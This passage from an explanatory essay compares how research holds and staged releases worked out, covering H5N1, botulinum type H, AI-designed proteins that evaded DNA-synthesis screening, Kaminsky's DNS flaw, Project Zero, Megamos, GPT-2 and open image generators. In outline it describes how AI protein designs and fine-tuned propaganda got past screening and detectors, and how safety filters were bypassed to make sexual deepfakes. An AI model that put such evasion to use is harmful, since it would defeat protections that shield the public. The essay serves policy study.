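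US policy has since turned against such experiments. In April 2012 NIH director Francis Collins called this research "critically important" (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). In July 2026 the government prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a biological agent more transmissible and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still get funding after a stricter review (Mondaq, 2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*). Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, says it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

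### Botulinum toxin "type H"

In 2013 two papers described what the researchers believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, but the researchers reported that the antitoxins for the seven known types, A to G, did not neutralise the new one. They feared that somebody could use its gene sequence to obtain a poison with no treatment. Scientists normally deposit such sequences in a public database, but the researchers asked to publish without doing so, and the journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against the new type.

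That reason implied that the sequence could be published once there was an antitoxin. But withholding it made an antitoxin harder to develop because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, it severely limited the number of research groups that could work on a treatment.

The hold also limited how many people could check the original claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the first findings. The toxin differed less from the known types than first reported, and an existing antitoxin worked against it. The hold had therefore protected people from a much smaller danger than first thought, and had slowed the tests that revealed the mistake.

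The researchers could not have known this in 2013. If they had been right, the sequence might have helped a terrorist, though Lewis and colleagues say a terrorist group would have needed considerable sophistication to turn it into a weapon. They add that this is steadily becoming easier, but think at least limited disclosure may have been better on balance. The researchers could have offered the sequence early to a few laboratories that develop antitoxins.

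Scientists who withhold a sample or sequence can keep a lead over competitors, even if they have nothing to sell. A commentary on the later tests warned that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". This does not show that the discoverers of type H had such a motive.

### AI-designed proteins and managed access

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for genes that encode dangerous proteins. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object.

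A team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether AI tools could get designs past these checks. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins slipped through. The team then helped the makers of the screening software improve it. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the proteins would work.

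*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, after the repairs. The paper presented the main findings, but the authors placed the sensitive data under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, reviews researchers' requests for the data. The arrangement also allows material to be released later if appropriate.

The US government had failed to set up a system like this for the H5N1 papers. The system still has a drawback, because outside scientists must apply before they can check or extend the work. But they have a way to get the material. By contrast, *Nature* published the 2024 paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, without the program's code.

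The published findings have caused no known harm, though they have been public for little more than a year. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad the team had recognised the problem early. They thought it would be harder to predict which future synthetic proteins might be dangerous, since existing software screens for known dangerous ones.

### SATAN, released despite the warnings

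The protein researchers told the makers of the screening software first, following a practice from computer security, where researchers had argued for years about whether to withhold information about flaws at all.

On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), a free program. It scanned the computers on a network and reported their weaknesses to the user, whether an administrator or an intruder. Newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons, according to the blog post *Hackers Given Cyber Rocket Launchers* (2025).

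Only Farmer and Venema could decide whether to hold the program back, and they released it. The CERT Coordination Center, a US team that helps organisations respond to security problems, gave administrators some warning. Its *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), published two days before the release, described a test version the team had examined.

Intruders could already use a rival scanner called ISS. In an argument on the Bugtraq mailing list that April, Ley, of the German response team DFN-CERT, complained that a critic of SATAN was advertising his own scanner. Ley doubted that Farmer and Venema would give away a small version, improve it with the public's feedback, and then sell the better version at a very high price. Some warnings about the free program may therefore have come from people who stood to lose customers to it.

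SATAN was easier to use than earlier tools, so it probably helped beginners more than experienced intruders. Nobody seems to have counted how many break-ins it led to. The CERT Coordination Center's later advisory covered narrower problems, namely that the program could expose its own password and that modified copies had been reported. Newer scanners, including Nessus and SAINT, eventually replaced it, according to Day in Tech History's *April 5, 1995*. Withholding SATAN would have kept a useful tool from administrators, and the existence of ISS suggests that it would not have kept scanners from intruders for long.

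### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky accidentally discovered a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), whose servers look up the numerical address of the computer that hosts a website. The flaw made it unexpectedly easy to get a server to store a false address. Anyone who relied on that server and typed the name of their bank's website could then end up at a criminal's copy of it.

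The weakness was in how servers recognised a genuine answer. They sent each question with a random number that had 65,536 possible values, and would accept a false answer from an attacker who guessed the number. Most servers also sent every question through the same port, a numbered channel for network traffic. The patch made them choose at random among roughly 16,000 ports. An attacker then had to guess both numbers, which raised the possible combinations to about a billion. Faber's (2008) slides on CERT's part in the repair give the figures behind this calculation.

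The patch made the attack much harder but did not remove the underlying flaw. It also gave clever readers a clue to the flaw, because every DNS vendor had suddenly started choosing ports at random.

Kaminsky and CERT had to coordinate an unusually large number of companies. They met with some of these companies at Microsoft's offices on 31 March. CERT then contacted roughly 150 vendors, first with a survey that gave no details and later with a technical description and a timetable. It encrypted these messages with PGP, the program that US Customs had investigated as an illegal export in the 1990s. The vendors released their patches together 99 days after the meeting.

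| Date in 2008 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Almost all DNS vendors release patches together | 0 |
| 21 July | The details leak | 13 |
| 23 July | Somebody publishes attack code | 15 |
| 28 July | First reports of possible attacks | 20 |
| 6 August | Kaminsky explains the flaw at the Black Hat conference | 29 |

These dates come from timelines by DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators, and the news site CircleID. They show two consecutive holds. The first successfully kept the flaw secret until vendors had patches. The second was meant to give administrators 29 days to install the patches before the details became public, but it lasted 13 days.

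Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate in public during the second period. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* recounts that the researcher Halvar Flake nevertheless posted a guess on his blog, and someone at Matasano Security corrected some of the details in another post. Kaminsky had told a researcher at Matasano about the flaw in confidence, to help persuade people to patch. He had also briefed sceptical colleagues the day after the patch came out. He needed respected experts to vouch for him because he was asking administrators to do urgent work without telling them exactly why, but each expert he told made a leak more likely.

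After the leak, Kaminsky urged administrators to patch immediately, even if they had to stay late. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier defended Kaminsky but was surprised that the secret had lasted so long when so many people knew it. Schneier thought it must already have reached criminals, and saw no reason to believe that Kaminsky was the first to find the flaw.

The observed harm seems small for such a major flaw, at least in the weeks when people were watching closely. One victim in late July had written some of the attack code. eWeek's *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted* concluded from Kaminsky's figures that a significant number of companies had protected themselves by the time of his August talk. If the details had come out in March, none of those companies would have had a patch to install.

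The scare also strengthened the case for a more thorough fix, DNSSEC, which lets servers check that an answer is genuine. Operators added it to the top level of DNS in July 2010, but website owners had still not widely adopted it six years later, according to eSecurity Planet's *The Black Hat Kaminsky DNS Flaw* (2016).

### How coordinated disclosure got a 90-day deadline

Kaminsky's arrangement was a large example of coordinated disclosure, a compromise between two older practices. Researchers who reported flaws privately often found that vendors ignored them, because a flaw the public didn't know about did vendors no harm. In the 1990s many researchers therefore published everything at once on lists such as Bugtraq. This pressured vendors but exposed users before they could protect themselves.

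Reporting a flaw privately, with a deadline for publication, keeps much of the pressure on the vendor and gives users a better chance of getting a patch before the flaw is made public. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center set a default deadline of 45 days. In 2014 Google started Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, and gave vendors 90 days. Many other researchers have since adopted the same period.

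The length of the deadline is also a compromise. A short deadline may pass before a careful vendor has finished its patch, while a long one gives criminals more time to find the flaw themselves. Economists have built formal models of this choice, but the 90-day deadline is a working convention.

Google has changed the details several times. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days by default, even if the vendor fixed the flaw sooner, partly so that vendors would write more thorough patches and more users would install them. At that time vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported within the deadline, according to Security Magazine. This fits the view that deadlines work, but doesn't show how quickly the same vendors would have acted without one.

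*Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021) describes the rule the team adopted in 2021. If the vendor releases a patch within 90 days, Project Zero now waits another 30 days after that before publishing, so that users can install it. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes anyway. Project Zero states this 90-day deadline in every report (Google Project Zero, 2019), so the vendor knows from the first day when the hold will end.

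A patch can still take a long time to reach users when one company's product contains another's. A phone maker, for example, may have to build a chip maker's patch into its own software first. For this reason, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also publish a short notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change because it lets customers see that a patch is due but could also show attackers where to look.

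### Megamos and the carmaker's case

Volkswagen and several other carmakers used a chip called Megamos Crypto to stop a car from starting unless the right key was present. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands figured out how the chip's secret algorithm worked, found weaknesses in it, and planned to present their paper at a conference in August 2013. They had told the chip's maker of the weaknesses about nine months earlier.

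Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop them. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, blocking publication until a full trial. The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) described the 46-paragraph judgment as short.

Volkswagen had a serious argument against printing the algorithm, which it said was confidential and would help organised thieves steal cars. It would have accepted a version of the paper without it. DNS vendors could fix their product with a software update, but Volkswagen would have had to replace parts in millions of people's cars and keys, which would have taken far longer than ninety days. In the meantime the owners would have borne the risk, although they had no say in the design of the chip or the publication of the paper.

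The researchers answered that the public ought to know about weak locks and that criminals might know already. They had recovered the algorithm from Tango Programmer, car-key software sold online since 2009. The judge thought the software's makers had probably not obtained the algorithm legitimately. He recognised the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of the cars until the case could be tried.

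The trial never took place. The researchers reached an agreement with Volkswagen and published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Two years was a long time to withhold the whole paper if only that sentence needed to be removed. Nobody knows how many thieves used the weakness before or after publication, so it is unclear whether the injunction prevented thefts.

The delays in publishing the Kaminsky and Megamos flaws both kept technical details from criminals, but they gave the vendors different incentives. The DNS vendors knew the details would come out in August whether they were ready or not. Volkswagen had an open-ended injunction, and delay spared it embarrassment and perhaps the cost of a recall, so it was under less pressure to repair the cars.

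Administrators could install a patch for the DNS flaw knowing only that it was serious. Car owners had no patch, and without the paper they had little reason to buy a steering lock. Meanwhile, any thief who read about the lawsuit learned that the chip had a weakness worth finding.

The difference in motives was less clear-cut. Kaminsky saved the explanation for a talk at a famous conference, and the suspense may have helped his reputation. Volkswagen may have been sincerely worried about its customers. Kaminsky's delay served users better mainly because it came with a patch and a date for disclosure.

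### Holds that had an exit condition

An exit condition is a stated test that ends a hold once it is met. Only some of these holds had one from the start.

| Hold | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of the H5N1 papers | None stated | The board reversed its advice after about three months |
| H5N1 research pause | 60 days | The researchers ended it after a year |
| US funding pause, 2014 | A new federal policy | The pause ended in December 2017 with a new review system |
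| Botulinum type H sequence | Implied: an antitoxin | Tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked |
| Details of the DNS flaw | 6 August 2008 | They leaked on 21 July |
| Project Zero reports | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | Vendors usually meet the deadline |
| Megamos paper | A trial | The parties agreed on an edited version after two years |
| AI protein data | No fixed date | Vetted researchers can apply for access |

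The holds without an exit condition were not always the longest. Redaction of the H5N1 papers ended quickly because the arrangement was failing, and nobody had used the time to finish a particular task. The DNS vendors had a task and a shared date by which they had to be ready.

The flu researchers planned to pause their experiments for 60 days, but they extended the pause because governments had not settled how to oversee the work. They wanted to resume once certain conditions were in place, and they eventually judged that this was true in some countries and nearly true in others. Because the researchers had set the conditions themselves, they could also decide when those conditions had been met.

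In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for certain experiments on flu and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It said the pause would last until it had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, and it allowed exceptions for urgent work. The review included two public symposia, a risk-benefit study by a contractor and new advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The pause lasted more than three years, but researchers could see what had to happen before they could apply for money again.

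Fixed dates suit software because vendors can usually repair a flaw, after which publishing it does less harm. Most biological dangers can't be repaired this way. Waiting ninety days would not have made H5N1 less deadly, so the board had nothing obvious to wait for. The AI protein study was the closest to a software case because the screening programs could be updated. Once they had been, the researchers could publish their main result, but they restricted the riskier data to people whose reasons for wanting it had been checked.

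## Was GPT-2 too dangerous to release?

GPT-2 was probably not too dangerous to release. OpenAI withheld the full model for 264 days in 2019 and found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions it had published. Two students released a copy of the full model before the hold ended. The abuses OpenAI predicted eventually appeared, but mostly with much better models.

Kaminsky kept quiet while the makers of DNS software finished a patch. OpenAI had nothing to patch, so it used the delay to study how people might misuse machine-written text and how to detect it.

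### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, so the model could continue an opening sentence one word at a time. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI estimated that it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

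In its announcement on 14 February 2019, OpenAI wrote "we are not releasing the trained model" and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, and withheld the training text and code along with the full model. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its work, but it expected withholding the material to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but set no condition for releasing the full model.

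The phrase "too dangerous to release" came largely from the press. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, under embargo. The email discussed both the new model and the ethics of releasing such models in general, and many headlines conflated the two. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't known this particular model to be dangerous, but hadn't been sure it was safe. The correction did not catch on, and that August IFLScience attributed the phrase to OpenAI in the headline *The creators of this fake news generator once said it was too dangerous to release*.

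### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced in May that it would release the model in stages. It had trained four sizes and published them from the smallest to the largest:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8 per cent | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
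| August | 774 million | About half | A report and a model contract for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Full | A better detector and an updated report |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models usually write more coherently, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to people with bad intentions. Releasing a small model first let OpenAI's staff watch how people used it and study how to detect generated text before deciding whether to release a larger one. OpenAI also hoped the public would learn to be more suspicious of what it read.

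OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May partly because many other groups could already train a similar one.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them if none existed. By November other organisations had published larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer do much to limit access to the capability. OpenAI had nevertheless kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case.

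Four universities and institutes got early access to the larger models for research. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. These terms protected the model but gave OpenAI some control over what outsiders published about it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

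### Did people believe its news stories?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In early experiments, the model wrote continuations of a real New York Times article, and a person chose the best ones. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged the machine's stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real Times articles. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in August, it said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

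Somebody running a large disinformation campaign might not have time to pick the best stories by hand. Kreps and McCain therefore ran another experiment, this time without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

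| Model | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The lowest score averages about 2.7 out of 4 per question, and the highest about 3. Some readers called the stories fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written them. Many noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

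The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full one. The scores are less reassuring about the previous release, because credibility rose most between the 355-million and 774-million models. OpenAI had released the latter in August, before Kreps and McCain reported these results in October. They did not test the smallest model, so their scores don't show how much the May release added to credibility. All the stories were also about one subject, and a reader can find a story credible without changing any opinion.

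### Could anyone detect the text?

OpenAI's first detector used only the words and pairs of words in a text. People wrote half of the test passages and GPT-2 wrote the other half, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The detector was 88 per cent accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74 per cent accurate on text from the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI released with the full model, was about 95 per cent accurate.

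OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would have to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, and a machine wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time catches 9,500 of those but also wrongly flags 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9 per cent, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

The detection research also exposed a weakness in releasing small models first. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on the smallest model's text was about 99 per cent accurate on that text but only about 79 per cent accurate on the largest model's. Defenders who had practised on the smallest model would have been badly prepared for the largest. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing hundreds of thousands of sample passages from models of every size, including those it was still withholding.

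These samples weaken Vanya Cohen's argument that withholding the model held up work on countermeasures. OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, which did better at this task than a GPT-2 of similar size. But samples could not replace the model entirely, because someone who wants to avoid detection can fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen kind of text). When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one early detection method fell to 76 per cent. Outside researchers could run that kind of test on the full model only if they were partners or had built a copy.

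### Extremists, spammers and governments

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, one of the four partners, tested whether GPT-2 could write propaganda. They fine-tuned separate versions on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing, then had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world.

The four versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorts texts by topic could mostly tell them apart. The imitation was sometimes imperfect. The white supremacist version, for example, attacked Christianity for several sentences before returning to Islam, apparently because a manifesto in its training text included such arguments to rebut them.

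Fine-tuning also caused Grover, a detector built by other researchers, to miss most of the propaganda. But Grover almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the group was using a language model.

This test showed that extremists could have used GPT-2 to write propaganda, which justified some concern. It did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, or how much it would add to what extremists already write themselves.

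OpenAI's staff looked for attempts to misuse GPT-2 on websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some people discussing misuse, but no clear evidence that they were sharing malicious code. These people showed little technical skill, and their interest had faded by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussions. Publicity about withholding the model may have created some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was worried about.

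OpenAI admitted that it could not see what skilled criminals and intelligence agencies were doing, since they don't usually plan on public forums. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It expected staged release to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills, but by its own evidence those people were not close to using the model. The most capable groups could have trained their own, so there was little misuse in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 could prevent.

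### The copies

Most of the groups that copied GPT-2 in 2019 did so privately. Students made two of the public attempts, which suggest how hard the model was to copy.

In June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, but he then changed his mind. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google let him use its specialised computers for free, and the training took about a week.

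His model turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's. On two standard tests of predicting text, where lower scores are better, it scored 44 and 109, while GPT-2 scored 19 and 9. Leahy's *Addendum* attributed the gap to differences in the training set-up, since he had at least as much computing power as OpenAI. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, but still kept it private, partly because somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a better one. Withholding it therefore did not deprive anyone of an adequate substitute for GPT-2.

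The second attempt succeeded. In late August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, former master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model with two Brown colleagues. *OpenGPT-2* reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Gokaslan and Cohen had no experience with language models and reused much of the code from Grover, another text generator. They estimated the cost of the computing at about $50,000, though Google had provided theirs for free. They had tried several times to get technical details from OpenAI, without success.

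Their model came out about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before the official release. Anyone who wanted a full-sized GPT-2 therefore had to wait about six months at most.

Gokaslan and Cohen also published the collection of web pages they had used to train their model. Four years later it was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in one month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Facebook used the dataset to develop RoBERTa, on which OpenAI built its best detector of GPT-2 text. The detector therefore depended partly on data the students had collected to get around OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

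### What the critics said

Most academic researchers who commented on the announcement disliked it. The day after, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Packt Hub collected some of the reactions from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, since other groups were working on similar models and could not check OpenAI's results. Mark Riedl thought withholding the model made good work look even better while preventing anyone from replicating it.

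Journalists' early access caused particular resentment. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained that reporters had seen the large model's results before its release, but no researchers he knew of had. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies.

OpenAI never claimed that withholding GPT-2 would stop a determined group. Clark answered that somebody had to start a discussion about how to assess such risks and who should assess them. From May, OpenAI shared the models with partners, which met part of the complaint about access, but only for the organisations it had chosen.

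The critics' two main objections, that GPT-2 was easy to copy and that withholding it obstructed science, are hard to reconcile. Withholding an easily copied model can't have obstructed science very much, and if GPT-2 was hard to copy, withholding it may have kept it from some people who would have misused it. The replications suggest that the difficulty was somewhere in between. Copying the model took weeks of work and about $50,000 of computing, unless Google donated the computing. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but many university researchers and petty spammers could not. Withholding GPT-2 affected both groups, though only the researchers are known to have wanted it badly.

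OpenAI had supporters too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with older tools such as Photoshop missed the point, because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Her verdict seems the fairest from the time, because it separates the effect of withholding GPT-2 from the value of trying a staged release.

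### Was the forecast wrong or early?

The period after November 2019, when anyone could download the full version of GPT-2, is a better test of OpenAI's forecast than the months when the company withheld the model. The full release did not bring the wave of fake news and spam that OpenAI had imagined.

Clark, who had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, returned to the question five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use of language models was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. This is one participant's impression, not a count of incidents, though Clark was admitting a mistake and had no obvious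 reason to exaggerate it.

He thought OpenAI got the timing wrong because its staff had asked what an organisation like their own would do with GPT-2 if it were evil. Few such organisations exist, and misuse did not become widespread until ordinary people could use a language model by typing into a simple website. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an easy public tool for generating text could help unskilled people do harm, but said they could not predict when one would appear.

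Researchers have since directly measured some of the abilities that OpenAI worried about. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment by a multinational group in which AI models, particularly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than people at steering others towards an answer, whether it was true or false. Kreps and McCain had shown only that readers found GPT-2's stories credible. The later experiment measured whether a model could change people's answers, which is closer to what a propagandist wants.

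OpenAI was thus wrong about GPT-2, and it is generous to say it was early about language models in general. Its list of misuses gave no dates and no estimate of the harm, so almost any later abuse could count as a correct prediction. Clark conceded that OpenAI had made strong claims based on too few experiments. For example, it had compared fake news stories with real ones but had done nothing similar for impersonation.

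Even if the forecast had been correct, withholding the model would not have worked for long. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 had become 200 times cheaper in five years, and Willison (2024) described a way to train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. Clark also suspected that withholding the model led to more copies than an ordinary release would have, because it made people want to prove OpenAI wrong. This explanation fits the students at Brown, who wanted to show how easy the model was to copy. It is less convincing for companies such as Nvidia, which trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters in the summer of 2019 and had good commercial reasons to do so anyway.

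### What later developers kept

A few laboratories quickly copied staged release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about as large as the GPT-2 models already public. The practice did not last. According to The Decoder, developers later preferred to test a model, add safeguards and then release it.

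OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and let customers use the model through a programming interface, with the model running on OpenAI's computers. This was close to the easy-to-use public tool that its researchers had warned about, but it gave OpenAI control over users that releasing GPT-2 in progressively larger versions had not.

Developers kept many of the practices OpenAI used during the delay. They now routinely test models for misuse before release and publish a document about the risks, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 in a short "model card". They have also continued to restrict access to chosen partners in some cases, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

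In 2022, Stability AI used another form of staged release for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It let people use the model on hosted computers before it published the weights, but Solaiman records that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

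## What happened when one AI developer held back and another released?

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the original. By 2022 several well-funded companies were building the same kinds of AI model, and when one developer held a model back, the public usually got something similar within five months. Holding back mostly kept the cautious developers' own products from being misused, but there is little sign that it slowed anyone else.

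These cases are like rough natural experiments, in which a researcher compares similar cases that happened to be treated differently. But the models differed in quality, training data and safeguards as well as in who could use them. The developers also influenced each other, so the release of one model does not show what would have happened if its rival had never existed. And reported harms increase when more people look for them.

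The comparisons can still test whether a developer's decision to hold back alone lasts only until the first capable rival releases its model, and whether the harm that occurs is often different from the one the developer warned about.

| Model held back | Ready or announced | What people could use instead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) and Imagen (Google), image generators | April and May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Under five months |
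| Claude (Anthropic), chatbot | Summer 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About three months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI), voice cloning | Late 2022 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | A few months at most |
| LLaMA (Meta), language model | February 2023 | A leaked copy of LLaMA, March 2023 | About a week |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), open-weight language model | July 2025 | Open models from Chinese developers | None, since some were already public |

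### Two restricted image generators and an open one

In May 2022, Google's researchers introduced Imagen, an image generator that turns a written description into a picture. Saharia, Chan and colleagues reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) that people preferred its pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration.

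Saharia and colleagues gave several reasons for withholding Imagen. People could use such a model for harassment or misinformation. Part of the training data came from a public collection in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes. The team promised to look for a way to let outsiders examine the model without opening it to everyone, but set no date. Meanwhile, nobody outside Google could check that Imagen was better than its rivals. Google did publish a detailed account of how Imagen worked, so it withheld the product more than the knowledge needed to build one.

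OpenAI restricted access to DALL-E 2, running it on its own computers and opening it to a small group in April 2022. In May it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and by late September anyone could sign up. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data. It also blocked requests that contained sexual terms or famous names, checked the finished pictures, and suspended users who kept making such requests.

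These safeguards worked fairly well. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

Stability AI, a start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could now run the model at home. The licence made users responsible for behaving ethically. The software came with a filter for unwanted images, which users could switch off. They could also "readily" adjust the filter's settings, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

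### Sexual images of real people

People faked sexual images long before 2022, with Photoshop and later with specialised AI tools, but convincing results took skill or a lot of time. Stable Diffusion made convincing fakes easier to produce, and early abusers mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022 a technique called DreamBooth made it possible to adapt the model to a particular person with three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online could become a target. Google researchers had developed DreamBooth using Imagen, and outsiders rebuilt it for Stable Diffusion.

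Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two large websites where people share AI models and found almost 35,000 versions adapted to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 versions they examined more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Making a new version took as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

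Many of these versions had descriptions that suggested they were for making sexual images, but not all of them were. Download counts don't measure how many images people made or how many victims there were, because someone who downloads a model may make thousands of images with it or never use it. Hawkins and colleagues could not count models that people shared privately.

Websites that offer to "undress" the person in a photograph gave the same ability to people who would never install an AI model. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 providers of sexual fakes, which together drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

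The same thing has since happened with video. OpenAI, Google and Runway kept their leading video generators on their own computers, while other developers published weights. Kamachee and colleagues compared how often ten families of open video models came up in searches of Reddit forums. Two families, from Alibaba and Stability AI, accounted for 86 per cent of the results in sexual forums but 40 per cent in ordinary ones. The comparison covered only open models, so it doesn't show how much more of this use they attract than closed ones.

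The problem came from Stable Diffusion's training data as well as its open weights. Stability AI trained early versions on poorly filtered web data that included pornography and some images of child abuse. A developer that removed such material before training could publish weights with less risk, although users could, through further training, restore some of the model's ability to generate it. The contrast with DALL-E 2 therefore reflects both OpenAI's control over access and its more careful choice of training data.

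### What the figures on children show

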